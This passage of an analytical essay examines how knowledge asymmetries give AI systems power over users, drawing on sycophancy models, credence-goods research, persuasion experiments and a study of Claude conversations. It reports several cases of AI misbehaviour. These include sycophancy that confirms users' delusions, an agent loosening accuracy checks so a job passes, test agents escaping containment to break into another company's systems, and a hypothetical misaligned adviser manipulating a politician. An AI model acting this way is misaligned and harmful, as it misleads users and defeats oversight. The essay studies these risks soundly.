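This user is not an ideal reasoner, because she gives sycophancy a probability of exactly zero, so no amount of evidence can make her suspect it. An impartial chatbot would agree with her at most 60% of the time, so the chance of 20 agreements in a row would be no more than 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000. An ideal reasoner would have started looking for another explanation long before the 20th agreement.

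Chandra and colleagues also modelled an informed user, who understands how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies and estimates its level of sycophancy, π, during the conversation. She was deluded much less often than an uninformed user. When π was between 0.1 and 0.5, she was still deluded significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot, but at higher levels she could detect the sycophancy. In Konigsberg's version, fewer than 0.2% of informed users were deluded at any level of sycophancy.

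The figure has to be low. Suppose 10,000 informed users each consider a claim that is true for half of them, and their chatbots vary in sycophancy as they expect. Because their assumptions are correct, at least 99% of those who become 99% sure that the claim is true must be right. No more than 5,000 can be right, so no more than about 50 can be wrong, which is 1% of the users for whom the claim was false. The rate can be higher at a particular level of sycophancy, but the average across all levels can't exceed 1%. The large effects in the model therefore come from a false assumption about the chatbot. Chandra and colleagues note that small effects still matter, since 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

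Preventing the chatbot from inventing evidence reduced the harm but did not eliminate it. When the user says that vaccines are dangerous, the chance that at least one of two real pieces of evidence supports her is 1 − 0.6², or 64%, compared with 40% for a piece picked at random. Chandra and colleagues used two pieces for convenience, but a real system has far more to choose from. With ten, the chance rises to 99.4%, so a ban on false statements restrains a system less as its stock of evidence grows. Informed users were more vulnerable to a truthful sycophant than to one that invented evidence, probably because selected truths are harder to recognise as flattery.

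Some of the model's other assumptions make the user more vulnerable than a real person. The chatbot is her only source of information, and she starts out undecided. Chandra and colleagues report that starting her closer to the truth lowers the rate of delusion, though the pattern stays the same. In one real case, someone came to believe they were living in a false universe. Most people start out very sure that they are not, so evidence as strong as the model assumes would take much longer to convince them.

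The model is also simplified in that its chatbot only reports evidence, which makes it less dangerous than a real one. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that 37.5% of the chatbot messages in its sample told users that they or their ideas had great significance. Such praise could make someone want to keep a belief, a motive a Bayesian doesn't have.

Konigsberg added a friend who talks to the user afterwards and treats her as an ordinary honest source. When π was 0.8, a naive user's friend ended up 9.8 percentage points less confident in the truth than the friend of someone who had used an impartial chatbot. For an informed user's friend, the gap was 9.4 points. Konigsberg concludes that vigilance protects the user but not the people around her. However, an informed user who discounts nearly everything a chatbot tells her stays close to 50% confident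 and has little to pass on. Much of the 9.4-point gap therefore probably arose because the friend learned little, not because a false belief spread.

### What bias adds

If a listener reasons perfectly and knows the speaker's procedure, knowing less than the speaker can do her only limited harm. The judge did no worse than if she had ignored the prosecutor, and the listener who knew how the system chose its five facts stayed at 50%. Such a listener can still miss a great deal that a more open speaker would have told her. Other people may also suffer from her decisions, as the innocent defendants did.

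She loses this protection if she is wrong about the procedure, and she can be wrong simply because nobody has told her what it is. The platform's customer and the naive chatbot user both followed Bayes' rule throughout. Training to avoid anchoring or framing effects would not have helped either of them.

Bias makes such errors more common and harder to correct. A 10% suspicion would have protected the listener from most of the five facts' effect, but truth bias keeps many people from being even that suspicious. Knowing about sycophancy may not be enough. Chandra and colleagues mention two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but continued to spiral. An informed Bayesian would always have discounted the sycophancy, but they also cite studies in which some people who noticed it became more sceptical while others accepted or even welcomed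 it.

*Under the Influence* (2026) cites research suggesting that people weigh advice much as a Bayesian model predicts, taking the adviser's reliability and interests into account. But it also cites evidence that they are not on guard against a speaker who has anticipated how they will interpret him. For example, a customer may discount a salesman's praise for an expensive laptop but not suspect that he is admitting a minor fault to win her trust.

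Bias also gives a speaker ways to influence people without hiding anything, such as the order of the numbers in the blackboard experiment. If the AI system disclosed all ten facts about the policy, a rational listener would stay at 50%, but the system might still sway a real person by choosing which fact to put first and how to word it.

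## When does knowing more give power over someone?

A dentist knows far more about teeth than her patients do, which is why they go to her. This is a *knowledge asymmetry*, which means one party knows more than the other about the matter, about the other party, or about how to influence them. It differs from a *power imbalance*, which exists when one party can alter the other's beliefs, choices or options far more than vice versa. People depended on better-informed doctors, lawyers and mechanics long before chatbots existed, and researchers have measured what some human experts do with their advantage.

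### Three kinds of knowledge

Suppose a car salesman knows that a certain model's gearbox tends to fail early. He also knows that his customer has just had twins and needs a car by Friday, and he has learnt that people rarely walk away after a long test drive. He knows more than she does about the car and how to influence her, and he also knows her situation.

People often have one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. An old friend may know the customer much better than the salesman does and know nothing about gearboxes. A confidence trickster can sell shares in a mine without understanding mining. For someone who wants to mislead, knowledge of the subject supplies the facts to mention or leave out. Knowledge of the person shows which facts she cares about and which she couldn't check, and knowledge of influence helps with the order and wording.

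Most human experts know their subject well but know only a little about each client and about persuasion. An AI assistant can know a good deal about all three, because its developers trained it on text about nearly everything, including psychology and salesmanship, and its users tell it about themselves.

### Two accounts of power

In 1957 the political scientist Robert Dahl proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. He suggested measuring it as a difference in probability:

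power over a choice = P(B makes it if A acts) − P(B makes it if A doesn't)

If 30% of patients with a bad knee would choose surgery unprompted, and 70% choose it when a surgeon recommends it, the surgeon's power over that choice is 40 percentage points, whether or not the operation helps them. Most persuasion experiments measure power in this sense, since they compare people who met a persuader with people who didn't.

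In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit says that one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, even if it never does. Interference is arbitrary, roughly, when nothing forces the dominating party to take the other's interests into account. A slave whose kind master never gives an order is still dominated, because the master could change his mind. Pettit counts deception and manipulation as interference, along with force.

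The two accounts can differ on an honest AI adviser that always recommends what is best for the user. Suppose a user plans to cash in her pension. The adviser shows her how much tax she would owe, she has an accountant check the figures, and she keeps the pension. The adviser had power over her in Dahl's sense, because she did something she wouldn't otherwise have done. But it didn't dominate her, because the accountant would have caught a false figure.

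Another user has asked the same adviser about money for years, and each time it has confirmed what he had already decided. By Dahl's measure, it has had no effect on his choices so far. He is still dominated on Pettit's account, because he never checks the advice and the company that runs the adviser could change its instructions at any time without telling him.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow applies Pettit's idea to superintelligent AI in *Friendly AI will still be our master*. He argues that even a benevolent system would make people unfree, much as the pets of kind owners are still pets. His argument applies only if the system can interfere in people's choices without regard to their interests. If its designers somehow made that impossible, the argument would no longer apply to the system, but anyone able to redesign it would then have that ability.

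Pettit's account condemns only unchecked power. An anaesthetist could kill any of her patients, but she does not dominate them, because colleagues, courts and a licensing board can hold her to account. For an AI adviser, then, how much the system knows matters less than what would happen if it misled somebody.

### When buyers can't judge what they bought

A buyer can judge a laptop's weight in the shop and its battery after a few weeks. She can't judge some purchases even after using them. If a mechanic replaces her brakes and the car stops properly, she still doesn't know whether the old ones would have lasted another year. The economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni named such purchases *credence goods* in 1973, because the buyer has to take their quality on trust.

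*What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2011) describes how a seller can exploit knowing more than the buyer. He can provide more than she needs (overtreatment), provide less than she needs (undertreatment), or charge for something he didn't provide (overcharging). The paper cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. A Japanese study found that the profit doctors made on a drug influenced how they prescribed it.

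Such figures don't prove fraud, because doctors' families may differ from other patients in their health or attitude to surgery, and a cautious mechanic may replace parts early in good faith.

Much of the advice people get from AI systems is a credence good too. If an assistant reviewing a tenancy agreement misses a harsh clause that never comes into play, the tenant will go on thinking the review was thorough. An assistant that claims to have compared forty insurance policies when it compared six gains trust it hasn't earned, even if the user pays nothing extra.

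### Estate agents and taxi drivers

Comparing what experts do for clients with what they do for themselves can show whether they use their advantage. Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, made this comparison for American estate agents. Agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more than comparable homes they sold for clients, and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer.

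The agent's pay explains why. Suppose she keeps 1.5% of the sale price, and a client's house would sell for $300,000 now or 3.7% more after another week and a half. Waiting would bring in an extra $11,100, but the agent's share would be only about $170, and to get it she would have to hold more viewings and risk losing the buyer. If the house were her own, she would keep nearly all of the extra $11,100. She can get the client to sell now without lying, just by calling the first decent offer a good one, because the client will never see the offer that would have come later.

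Levitt and Syverson could control only for house features recorded in their data, so some of the 3.7% may come from unrecorded differences, such as better upkeep. Even if all of it comes from bad advice, clients lose only a few per cent of the price, so the agent's power over them is limited.

The Athens taxi experiment gives firmer evidence about causes, because the researchers controlled what the drivers believed about their passengers. *Don't get taken for a ride* (Balafoutas, 2013) describes the final version, in which five undercover experimenters took 348 rides on 16 routes. They travelled in groups of three with the same starting point and destination. One played a local and only named the destination, in Greek. Another added, also in Greek, that he didn't know the city. The third said the same in English, which suggested that he didn't know the Greek fare system either.

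Drivers hardly ever took the apparent locals on detours, while detours for the other two groups were about twice as long on average. Drivers overcharged about one in five apparent foreigners, compared with around 5% of the Greek speakers, though most drivers were honest with everyone. The published version of *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2013) reports no apparent effect of how rich the passenger looked.

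The experimenters swapped roles, so the "foreigner" on one ride might be the "local" on the next. Only the driver's impression of how well they knew Athens changed. Drivers also cheated selectively. A Greek who seemed not to know the streets got a longer route but usually a correct bill. So to cheat a passenger, drivers needed to know what he would fail to notice as well as how to get around the city.

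Almost every question gives a chatbot information about how much the person asking knows. Someone who asks for "a fast laptop" reveals less expertise than someone who asks whether a particular model slows down when it gets hot. This inference can also help the person asking. Balafoutas and colleagues mention an experiment from the 1960s in which a man asked for directions in Boston, sometimes in the local accent and sometimes in a rural Missouri accent. People who heard the Missouri accent gave him longer and more detailed directions.

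### From knowledge to power

Together, these cases suggest that superior knowledge becomes power over someone to the extent that five conditions hold:

1. The better-informed party has different aims from hers.
2. She relies on that party for the decision.
3. She has no means of checking what she gets.
4. She can't turn to a rival adviser with different incentives.
5. The better-informed party loses nothing by misleading her.

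When a real estate agent sells her own house, seller and adviser have the same aims, so the adviser's greater knowledge doesn't put the seller at a disadvantage. In Athens, the fare system gave taxi drivers and passengers different aims. Balafoutas and colleagues estimate that a driver earned about €0.37 for each minute on a detour and €0.16 for each minute in a traffic jam. A passenger who follows the route on his phone can spot a detour, which is the same protection locals had.

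Having several advisers to choose from does not always protect a client. Home sellers usually have a choice of agents, yet clients' homes sold for less than agents' own homes. Presumably this is because agents all work for similar commissions, so each has the same reason to hurry the sale. Another adviser helps only if he gains from telling the client something different, or can show that his advice is better.

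A later experiment with 400 rides in Athens involves both checking and sanctions. According to Riley (2017), in *Credence goods and misbehaviour by unscrupulous sellers*, drivers were much more likely to overcharge when they knew someone else was paying the passenger's fare. Such a passenger could have questioned the bill as easily as anyone, but had less reason to.

On Pettit's account, an adviser can have power over someone even when they share the same aims. If the other four conditions hold, the adviser can interfere unchecked, and its aims determine only whether it does. An honest AI adviser can therefore pass every behavioural test and still leave its users in a position they would be right to object to.

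### A patient and a user

A surgeon who recommends a knee operation may have different aims from his patient if the hospital pays him for each operation, but she can ask how it pays him. Someone who asks an AI assistant whether to have the operation may not know whether the assistant's developer earns money from subscriptions, advertising or referrals. Even a user who knows this can't tell from it whether training on users' approval has made the assistant sycophantic.

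A patient relies on her surgeon more heavily for a single decision, especially in an emergency, than a user relies on an AI assistant. The user can close the chat window, but her reliance is more likely to build up by habit and spread across subjects, since she might ask the same assistant about her knee, her landlord and her sister in one evening.

Neither can find out afterwards how the knee would have done without surgery. The user can at least look up the studies the assistant mentions, but she may not. Most of the people who consulted Shaw and Nave's chatbot followed it even when it was wrong. The Athens locals did not necessarily watch the road either, but they were safe because the drivers thought they might. That protection works only if the adviser responds to the risk of being caught.

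A user of an AI system can get a second opinion more easily than a surgical patient can. The patient may wait weeks to see another surgeon, while another AI system will answer in seconds, often for free.

Sanctions work in the patient's favour, because a surgeon who recommends needless operations can lose his licence, his job and the respect of his colleagues. DeBardeleben (2026) argues in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that trusting a doctor partly means trusting the profession, the hospital and the law behind him, and that none of this trust transfers automatically to an AI system.

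### Accountability and memory

DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, is mainly concerned with AI agents that run scientific computing jobs. Suppose a physics simulation keeps failing and an agent must get it to finish. The agent could loosen the accuracy checks, which would complete the job and hide the problem. A scientist who did this knowingly would risk her career, and she would consider that risk before acting. Engineers can retrain an agent or switch it off, but it has no career to lose. The consequences fall on the people and organisations around it. DeBardeleben calls this *accountability asymmetry*.

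He accepts that making companies liable is important, but points out that liability can affect an action only through the safeguards a company puts in place beforehand. He also doubts that developers should give AI systems something to lose, since a system with a stake in its own survival might hide its faults or resist shutdown.

The argument is plausible, but DeBardeleben doesn't measure how much the fear of consequences improves human advice. Henry Schneider's field experiment on car repairs, described by Balafoutas and colleagues, suggests caution. He found many unnecessary repairs, many needed repairs left undone, and no sign that mechanics did better work when they had a reputation to protect. Customers can't punish a bad repair if they don't recognise it. Accountability asymmetry should therefore matter most where someone other than the user, such as an inspector or a court, could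 recognise bad advice.

Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, define *memory power asymmetry* as an imbalance that arises when one party can record, retain, retrieve and combine the history of a relationship far better than the other, and can choose which parts to bring up. This advantage grows with use. It differs from the salesman's knowledge of gearboxes because both parties were present for the events, but only one still has the details.

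In one of Dorri and Zwick's examples, a customer disputes a refused loan. The company produces old conversations as evidence, and the customer has no comparable record. In another, a financial assistant reminds a user that last January she regretted her impulse purchases. This may well help her, but it also makes the assistant the authority on what she said and felt. Between people, both sides forget, which makes it easier to forgive and to change. Like Pettit, Dorri and Zwick locate the problem in the capacity for misuse. They think that someone who expects a system to remember everything may start to censor herself, even if nobody ever misuses the record.

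These claims are propositions for others to test. One is that the harm is greater in long relationships with high stakes, and another is that it shrinks when users can see and delete what the system has stored. A user who can scroll back through her old conversations is arguably better placed than someone who has spent an hour on the phone to a bank. But her disadvantage is greater if the company can search and combine years of records across several services and she can't.

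### Rosenberg's seven asymmetries

Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, lists seven ways a person is at a disadvantage in conversation with an AI agent. He writes about smart glasses that could see and hear everything around the wearer, but most of the list applies to an ordinary chatbot. He argues that these asymmetries exist but doesn't measure them, so the last column of the table gives the nearest measurements from the persuasion and reliance experiments.

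| Asymmetry | The AI system's advantage | Nearest measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | Personal data about the user | Tailoring arguments to the listener mattered less than further training or better instructions |
| Emotional | Can read the user's feelings, while its own expressions are made up | None, since the experiments mostly used text |
| Continuity | A record of which tactics have worked on the user | None that separates it from other advantages |
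| Information | More facts than the user can check in time | Groups of conversations with more claims changed opinions more, and false claims worked about as well as true ones |
| Strategic | Training in sales, negotiation and psychology | Adding a list of manipulation tactics gave no clear overall benefit |
| Intelligence | Better reasoning and planning | Using a larger model mattered less than further training or better instructions |
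| Authority | Users think it is cleverer than they are | People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong advice |

The measured evidence is strongest for the information asymmetry. So far, AI systems have gained more advantage from knowing about the subject than from knowing about the listener or about psychology. But nearly all the experiments lasted minutes, so they would not have shown any advantage that takes months to build.

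Rosenberg also describes how the asymmetries could work together. An AI agent could try to influence a user, observe her reaction, adjust its tactics and try again, much as a thermostat keeps measuring a room's temperature and adjusting the heating to reach a target. The adversary in the squares game already did something like this, though only for a choice between two squares.

He says that several of these imbalances have no equivalent between people, which seems too strong. A large retailer keeps a file on each customer, trains its staff in sales tactics and can send a different person every time. A chatbot makes it cheap to do all of this for every customer.

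### Who holds the power?

If a retailer's chatbot steers the laptop buyer towards an expensive machine, she might blame the chatbot, the retailer, or the developer whose language model the retailer rents.

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose treating certain AI systems as actors in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They count something as an actor if others have to arrange their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions and can't easily avoid it. A customer is in that position when a fraud-detection system freezes their bank account. The law has long treated companies as actors without supposing that they have minds, and Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues likewise want to set aside the question of whether AI systems have minds.

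DeBardeleben warns against letting this obscure who is responsible. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody directed each step, and investigators later reconstructed about 17,600 of them. But OpenAI had told the agents to pursue advanced attacks, made them less likely to refuse, and relied on containment that failed. In DeBardeleben's view, saying that the model "went rogue" misplaces accountability.

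These positions are compatible, since people may have to reckon with a system even if someone else should answer for it. The buyer needs to know who gains from what the chatbot tells her and who could change it. The retailer writes the instructions, but the developer's training determines which ones the model will follow. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to promote conspiracy theories, it often argued against them. When Gressel and colleagues told models from three companies to deny being machines, the models always did so. The developers had restricted what an operator could do in the first case but not in the second.

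Developers don't fully control their systems either. Flattery, for example, seems to be partly an accident of training on users' ratings. By Dahl's measure, flattery has a real effect on users, but no person or company got them to do anything, so it is more like a hazard than an exercise of power.

AI systems also separate knowledge from power in a way that human expertise rarely does, because the system has the knowledge while whoever writes its instructions has much of the power. A crooked investment dealer who wanted a psychologist's help had to find one willing to give it. Sabour and colleagues' experiment suggests that he could now just give a chatbot a hidden aim. Ordinary users also have this power when they direct a system at other people, as a romance scammer does.

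### Is AI a normal technology?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that fears of superintelligence confuse capability with power. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, defines power as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans are biologically similar to their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them alter the climate. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they deny that AI's power has to increase too, since people can decide what AI systems are allowed to do.

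They prefer methods that engineers already use, such as auditing systems before and during use, giving each system only the permissions its task requires, stopping it automatically when it passes a safety threshold, and making its actions reversible. They don't propose that a person approve every action, because they expect that to turn into rubber-stamping.

These methods limit what a system can do directly more than what it can get people to do. A chatbot that can only write text has almost no permissions, but its user may still transfer her savings because of what it wrote. Here Narayanan and Kapoor rely on a prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, because they think skilled humans are already close to the limit of what is possible. They object that participants in AI persuasion experiments are usually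 asked only for an opinion, which requires no sacrifice, or for a small sacrifice, such as giving a £20 bonus to charity.

The later experiments don't settle this. AI systems have outperformed people at raising donations and at getting volunteers to install an app, but the donations came out of a £1 bonus and the app was harmless. Nobody has compared AI systems with trained people at persuading others to do something that does them real harm, and an ethics committee probably wouldn't allow such a study.

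The evidence is less favorable to one of Narayanan and Kapoor's supporting arguments, that the speed limits on human thought don't matter in most areas. Those limits seem to matter a great deal in political persuasion, since the AI systems' lead over the coached debaters disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues made the systems write as slowly and briefly as people do. Narayanan and Kapoor did qualify their claim by saying that it was unclear how much to allow for human impatience.

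They also hold that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people working with AI. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on the AI risk forum LessWrong, objects that this view credits every improvement in AI to the people using it. After losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov argued for years that a person with a computer could beat the strongest computer alone. According to the reply, the person had stopped adding anything by about 2013.

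On persuasion, the reply cites a study in which GPT-4 won most of its debates with people when it was given personal information about them. It also cites several suicides and one attempted assassination that reports have linked to chatbots. The debates were again about opinions. The deaths are much more serious, but they can't show whether a person would have been more or less persuasive than the chatbot, or how large a part the chatbot played.

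Treating a person and an AI system as a team ignores whose side the system is on, which matters to the laptop buyer. The retailer has an AI system and she may not. If she uses one of her own, the gap between them narrows.

### A second adviser, and a second look

An AI adviser faces more competition than the village doctor did. Suppose two chatbots each recommend the wrong laptop to 10% of buyers. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong for only 1% of buyers, and when they disagree, the buyer learns that at least one is mistaken. If their errors have the same cause, both could be wrong for as many as 10%, and their agreement would make the buyer more confident in the wrong laptop.

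Shared causes are easy to find. Developers train their models on much of the same text, and two shops may rent the same model under different names. Chatbots that learn from users' ratings also have similar incentives, as the estate agents did. Competition could make flattery worse, since people prefer the chatbots that flatter them. Competition should work best on matters that buyers can eventually judge for themselves.

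People also have knowledge advantages over AI systems that they never had over human experts. Developers can copy a model, give it the same case a thousand times with one detail changed, and compare its answers, which nobody can do with a surgeon. Outside researchers can do much of this too. Such tests can expose a bias that no single customer could detect.

Looking inside an AI system is less informative. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues note that even the people who design large neural networks struggle to understand them. Repeated testing can also miss problems. In Williams and colleagues' therapy experiment, a tester who didn't resemble the vulnerable users would have found nothing wrong. The advantage belongs mainly to developers and researchers, who may not run the test that a particular user needs or may not publish the result.

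A user can still run a small version of the Athens experiment. With any memory feature switched off, she can ask for a laptop recommendation as a beginner in one conversation and as an engineer with the same needs and budget in another, then compare the answers. A passenger can't make this comparison because he can't take the same ride twice as two different people. But a chatbot's answers vary between conversations, so the user would need a dozen or more conversations in each role before a difference meant much, and few people will do that to buy one laptop.

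## Does the imbalance appear in real use?

Most people in the persuasion experiments had agreed in advance to have a conversation. Researchers paid them, assigned them a partner and asked for their opinion at the end. Outside a study, people can ignore a message, so even a very persuasive AI system may influence hardly anyone. Short experiments also reveal little about the conditions that give an AI system power over people, such as whether they rely on it and whether they can check what it tells them.

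### A persuader that people can ignore

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts the laboratory results, including the finding by Hackenburg and colleagues that AI systems out-persuaded elite debaters and professional canvassers. But he argues that if these results carried over to ordinary life, we should be able to see the effects, because every political campaign and intelligence agency in the world can now use such a system. He says there is no evidence of such effects. His explanation is that AI systems can out-debate people but can't make them listen.

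Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, had made a similar argument two months earlier in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026). He argues that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing a view the person already holds is harder still. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, a campaign pays between $48 and $75 for each voter it persuades with a chatbot, compared with $100 by traditional methods. That is a useful advantage, but a rival could match it by spending up to about twice as much, or by using a chatbot too.

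Text messages in the 2026 American midterm elections give a rough idea of how much attention limits these systems. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, one Democratic firm, Vector Political, sent over 3 million messages, which led to over 35,000 conversations between voters and its AI agents. In general,

average effect on everyone contacted = share who join the conversation × average effect on those who join

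In a paid experiment, close to 100% of the people contacted have a conversation. If each of the firm's messages had gone to a different voter, that share would have been about 1.2%. Simon reports that conversations in one large experiment moved people by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. If only 1.2% of the people contacted moved by that much, the average effect across everyone contacted would be 0.12 points.

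The real share of voters who joined is probably higher, since the firm may have texted some people several times. But an exchange of texts may persuade less than a long conversation, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says it is unclear how many people would choose long, information-heavy conversations outside a study.

The head of the texting operation told CBS News that people engage with it, but he sells the service, and a count of conversations can't show whether anyone voted differently. Campaigns do have a knowledge advantage. They choose the material the agent can use and can receive full transcripts, while each voter sees only one conversation. Most states don't require anyone to tell voters that they are texting with a machine. Still, voters can stop replying, hear from the other candidate and vote in secret, so the campaign has little power over them.

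### People who come to the chatbot

Getting attention is much less of an obstacle for a chatbot that people already consult. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes how American candidates try to influence what chatbots tell voters. Run for Something, an organisation that encourages people to stand for office, built a tool to track these answers. The organisation found that chatbots often had no information about minor races and told voters that the office didn't exist. One candidate for the board of a transport district near Denver therefore got profiles for himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, an election information site, so that chatbots could find information about the race.

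The voters and his opponents presumably benefited from this. But a candidate could use the same method to make chatbots repeat his own account of his record. Voters who would recognize a leaflet as campaign material may take a chatbot's answer for neutral information without knowing who supplied it.

The tool's developer told Marketplace that candidates have "an immense amount of control" over these answers. The Denver example shows only that a candidate can try to get a race mentioned, which is much easier than getting a chatbot to favour him. David Rand, a Cornell professor, also described an experiment in which conversations of about six minutes changed some people's preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump, an effect three or four times that of a standard political advertisement. His team had built that chatbot to change people's votes, so the experiment measures what a company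 could do with its users' attention if it chose to, not what ordinary chatbots do.

### Would anyone see the effect?

Tadepalli assumes that successful persuasion would be visible. The essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* gives reasons to doubt this. It argues that the greater danger is an adviser people usually benefit from believing, and that people are wrong to picture persuasion as a salesman working on a reluctant customer.

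In the essay's example, a politician ignores his AI adviser's warning about an infrastructure bill, and he learns to listen to it after his state has to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Later the system tells him that a longtime human adviser is secretly undermining him. A remark by his chief of staff, a think-tank report and a flood of emails from voters all seem to support this, but each can be traced in some way to the same AI system. When he asks for opposing evidence, the system shows him the weakest arguments available. He would not describe any of this as persuasion, and no survey would record it.

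In the essay, the politician relies on the system, cannot check it independently and hears from no rival adviser, so the system has power over him and is not merely persuasive in conversation. A politician who distrusted it might escape that power, but according to the essay he would fall behind colleagues who act on the system's usually excellent advice.

However, the example is invented, and it assumes that an AI system is already trying to deceive people and that nobody has put safeguards in place. The essay has better evidence that governments are adopting AI, such as the American defence secretary's announcement in January 2026 that a second company's models would join Google's on the Pentagon's network. Adoption creates the opportunity for this kind of power, but it isn't evidence that anyone has used it.

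An effect could also be too small to detect and still decide an election. Suppose a million people vote, 200,000 of them ask a chatbot about the candidates, and it persuades 1% of those 200,000 to switch from one candidate to the other. The candidate they switch to gains 2,000 votes, or 0.2 percentage points, and the gap between the candidates changes by 4,000 votes. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points. A pollster would have to question about 240,000 people to reduce that margin to 0.2 points.

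This reply weakens the argument of those who make it, because nobody can cite an undetectable effect as evidence that the danger is real. Such an effect is also hardly the superhuman persuasion whose absence Tadepalli wants explained. Campaign consultants would want to advertise a method that wins votes, so the lack of clear successes in campaigns is some evidence that they don't have one. We can infer less from the lack of known successes among fraudsters and intelligence agencies, who would hide theirs and whose victims might not realize that an AI was involved. In the romance-scam experiment, hardly any of the volunteers seriously suspected that they were texting with a machine until the researchers told them.

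### What 1.5 million conversations contain

The best evidence about ordinary use comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. It defines a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, the study mainly measured the *potential* for each of these to happen.

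A small Claude model first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger one then graded the rest from "none" to "severe". A conversation counted as severe for *reality distortion*, for instance, if Claude confirmed a delusion or made something up. The models also looked for signs that harm had actually occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written. Finally, the researchers grouped summaries of similar conversations to study patterns while protecting users' privacy.

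| What the models looked for | Share of conversations | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential for reality distortion | 0.076% | 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had taken an action that didn't fit their values | 0.018% | 5,600 |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | About 0.3% | 300 |

These rates are low, but Sharma and colleagues point out that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. The risk also varies by subject. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

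Claude most often caused the problem by agreeing too readily with what users already believed, and seldom by inventing facts. When some users thought that people were following them, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof. In other conversations, it wrote complete romantic messages for users to send and specified how many hours to wait before sending them. Some people who sent such messages regretted it at once, and the researchers' summary includes the phrase "it wasn't me".

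### What users thought of those conversations

Users can give a conversation with Claude a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues graded over 500,000 rated conversations in the same way and found that those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs up than average. So did conversations in which users had apparently adopted a false belief. Ratings fell well below average only when there were signs that users had acted against their values or made judgements that were not their own, and these users often expressed regret.

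We would expect this pattern if people can recognise a message they wish they hadn't sent but can't recognise a false belief as false. A developer who relied on ratings would see low ratings for conversations that led to regretted messages, but high ratings for those that involved delusions.

Ratings are limited evidence because only some users give them, they apply to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more cautious answer. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model built to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. When they used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers to prompts designed to invite harm, the share of harmful answers changed little, whereas selecting by raw ratings might increase it.

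Among rated conversations, potential for harm became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why. Claude may have changed, people may have become more willing to confide in it, or a different group of users may have started giving ratings.

### A developer studying its own product

Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and Anthropic's models graded the transcripts. A model that tends to agree with users might also fail to mark agreement as a fault. The researchers compared the model's grades with people's and found that more than 95% were within one level of the human grade. This test is lenient because the scale has only four levels. A grade of "mild" passes if the human grade is "moderate", and random grades would often pass too. The researchers also warn against treating the results as precise rates.

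However, Anthropic had little to gain from reporting that its users like conversations that may harm them. Sharma and colleagues have published their instructions to the grading models, so other companies could repeat the study on their own records. Outsiders can't check this study properly because they don't have the conversations. The developer therefore has a knowledge advantage over anyone who wants to investigate it, as well as over its users.

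Despite its title, the study doesn't measure power in Dahl's sense, which would require knowing what users would have done without Claude. For example, someone who sent a scripted message might otherwise have written a worse one. The study also treats each conversation separately, so it can't show whether a person's reliance grows over months or whether she still has friends who would tell her she is wrong.

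Sharma and colleagues also did not find that anyone was steering these users towards a goal. Users usually asked for the validation or the script themselves. Some called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions, which gives whoever controls Claude's answers a way to exert power over them. The filter also removed conversations in which users showed malicious intent, so the rates exclude people who use Claude to mislead others.

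### When agents bargain for their owners

In all these cases, a person deals with an AI system directly. People may increasingly let AI agents deal with each other, and then an imbalance can arise between the two owners even if each agent is loyal. For example, the laptop buyer could send an agent to negotiate with the retailer's and lose money because hers was weaker.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, simulated such sales for cars, electronics and property. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. The buyer's agent had a budget and instructions to get the lowest price. To measure what a weak agent costs its owner, the researchers compared 39 sales that every pair of agents completed, using sales between two copies of a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, as the baseline.

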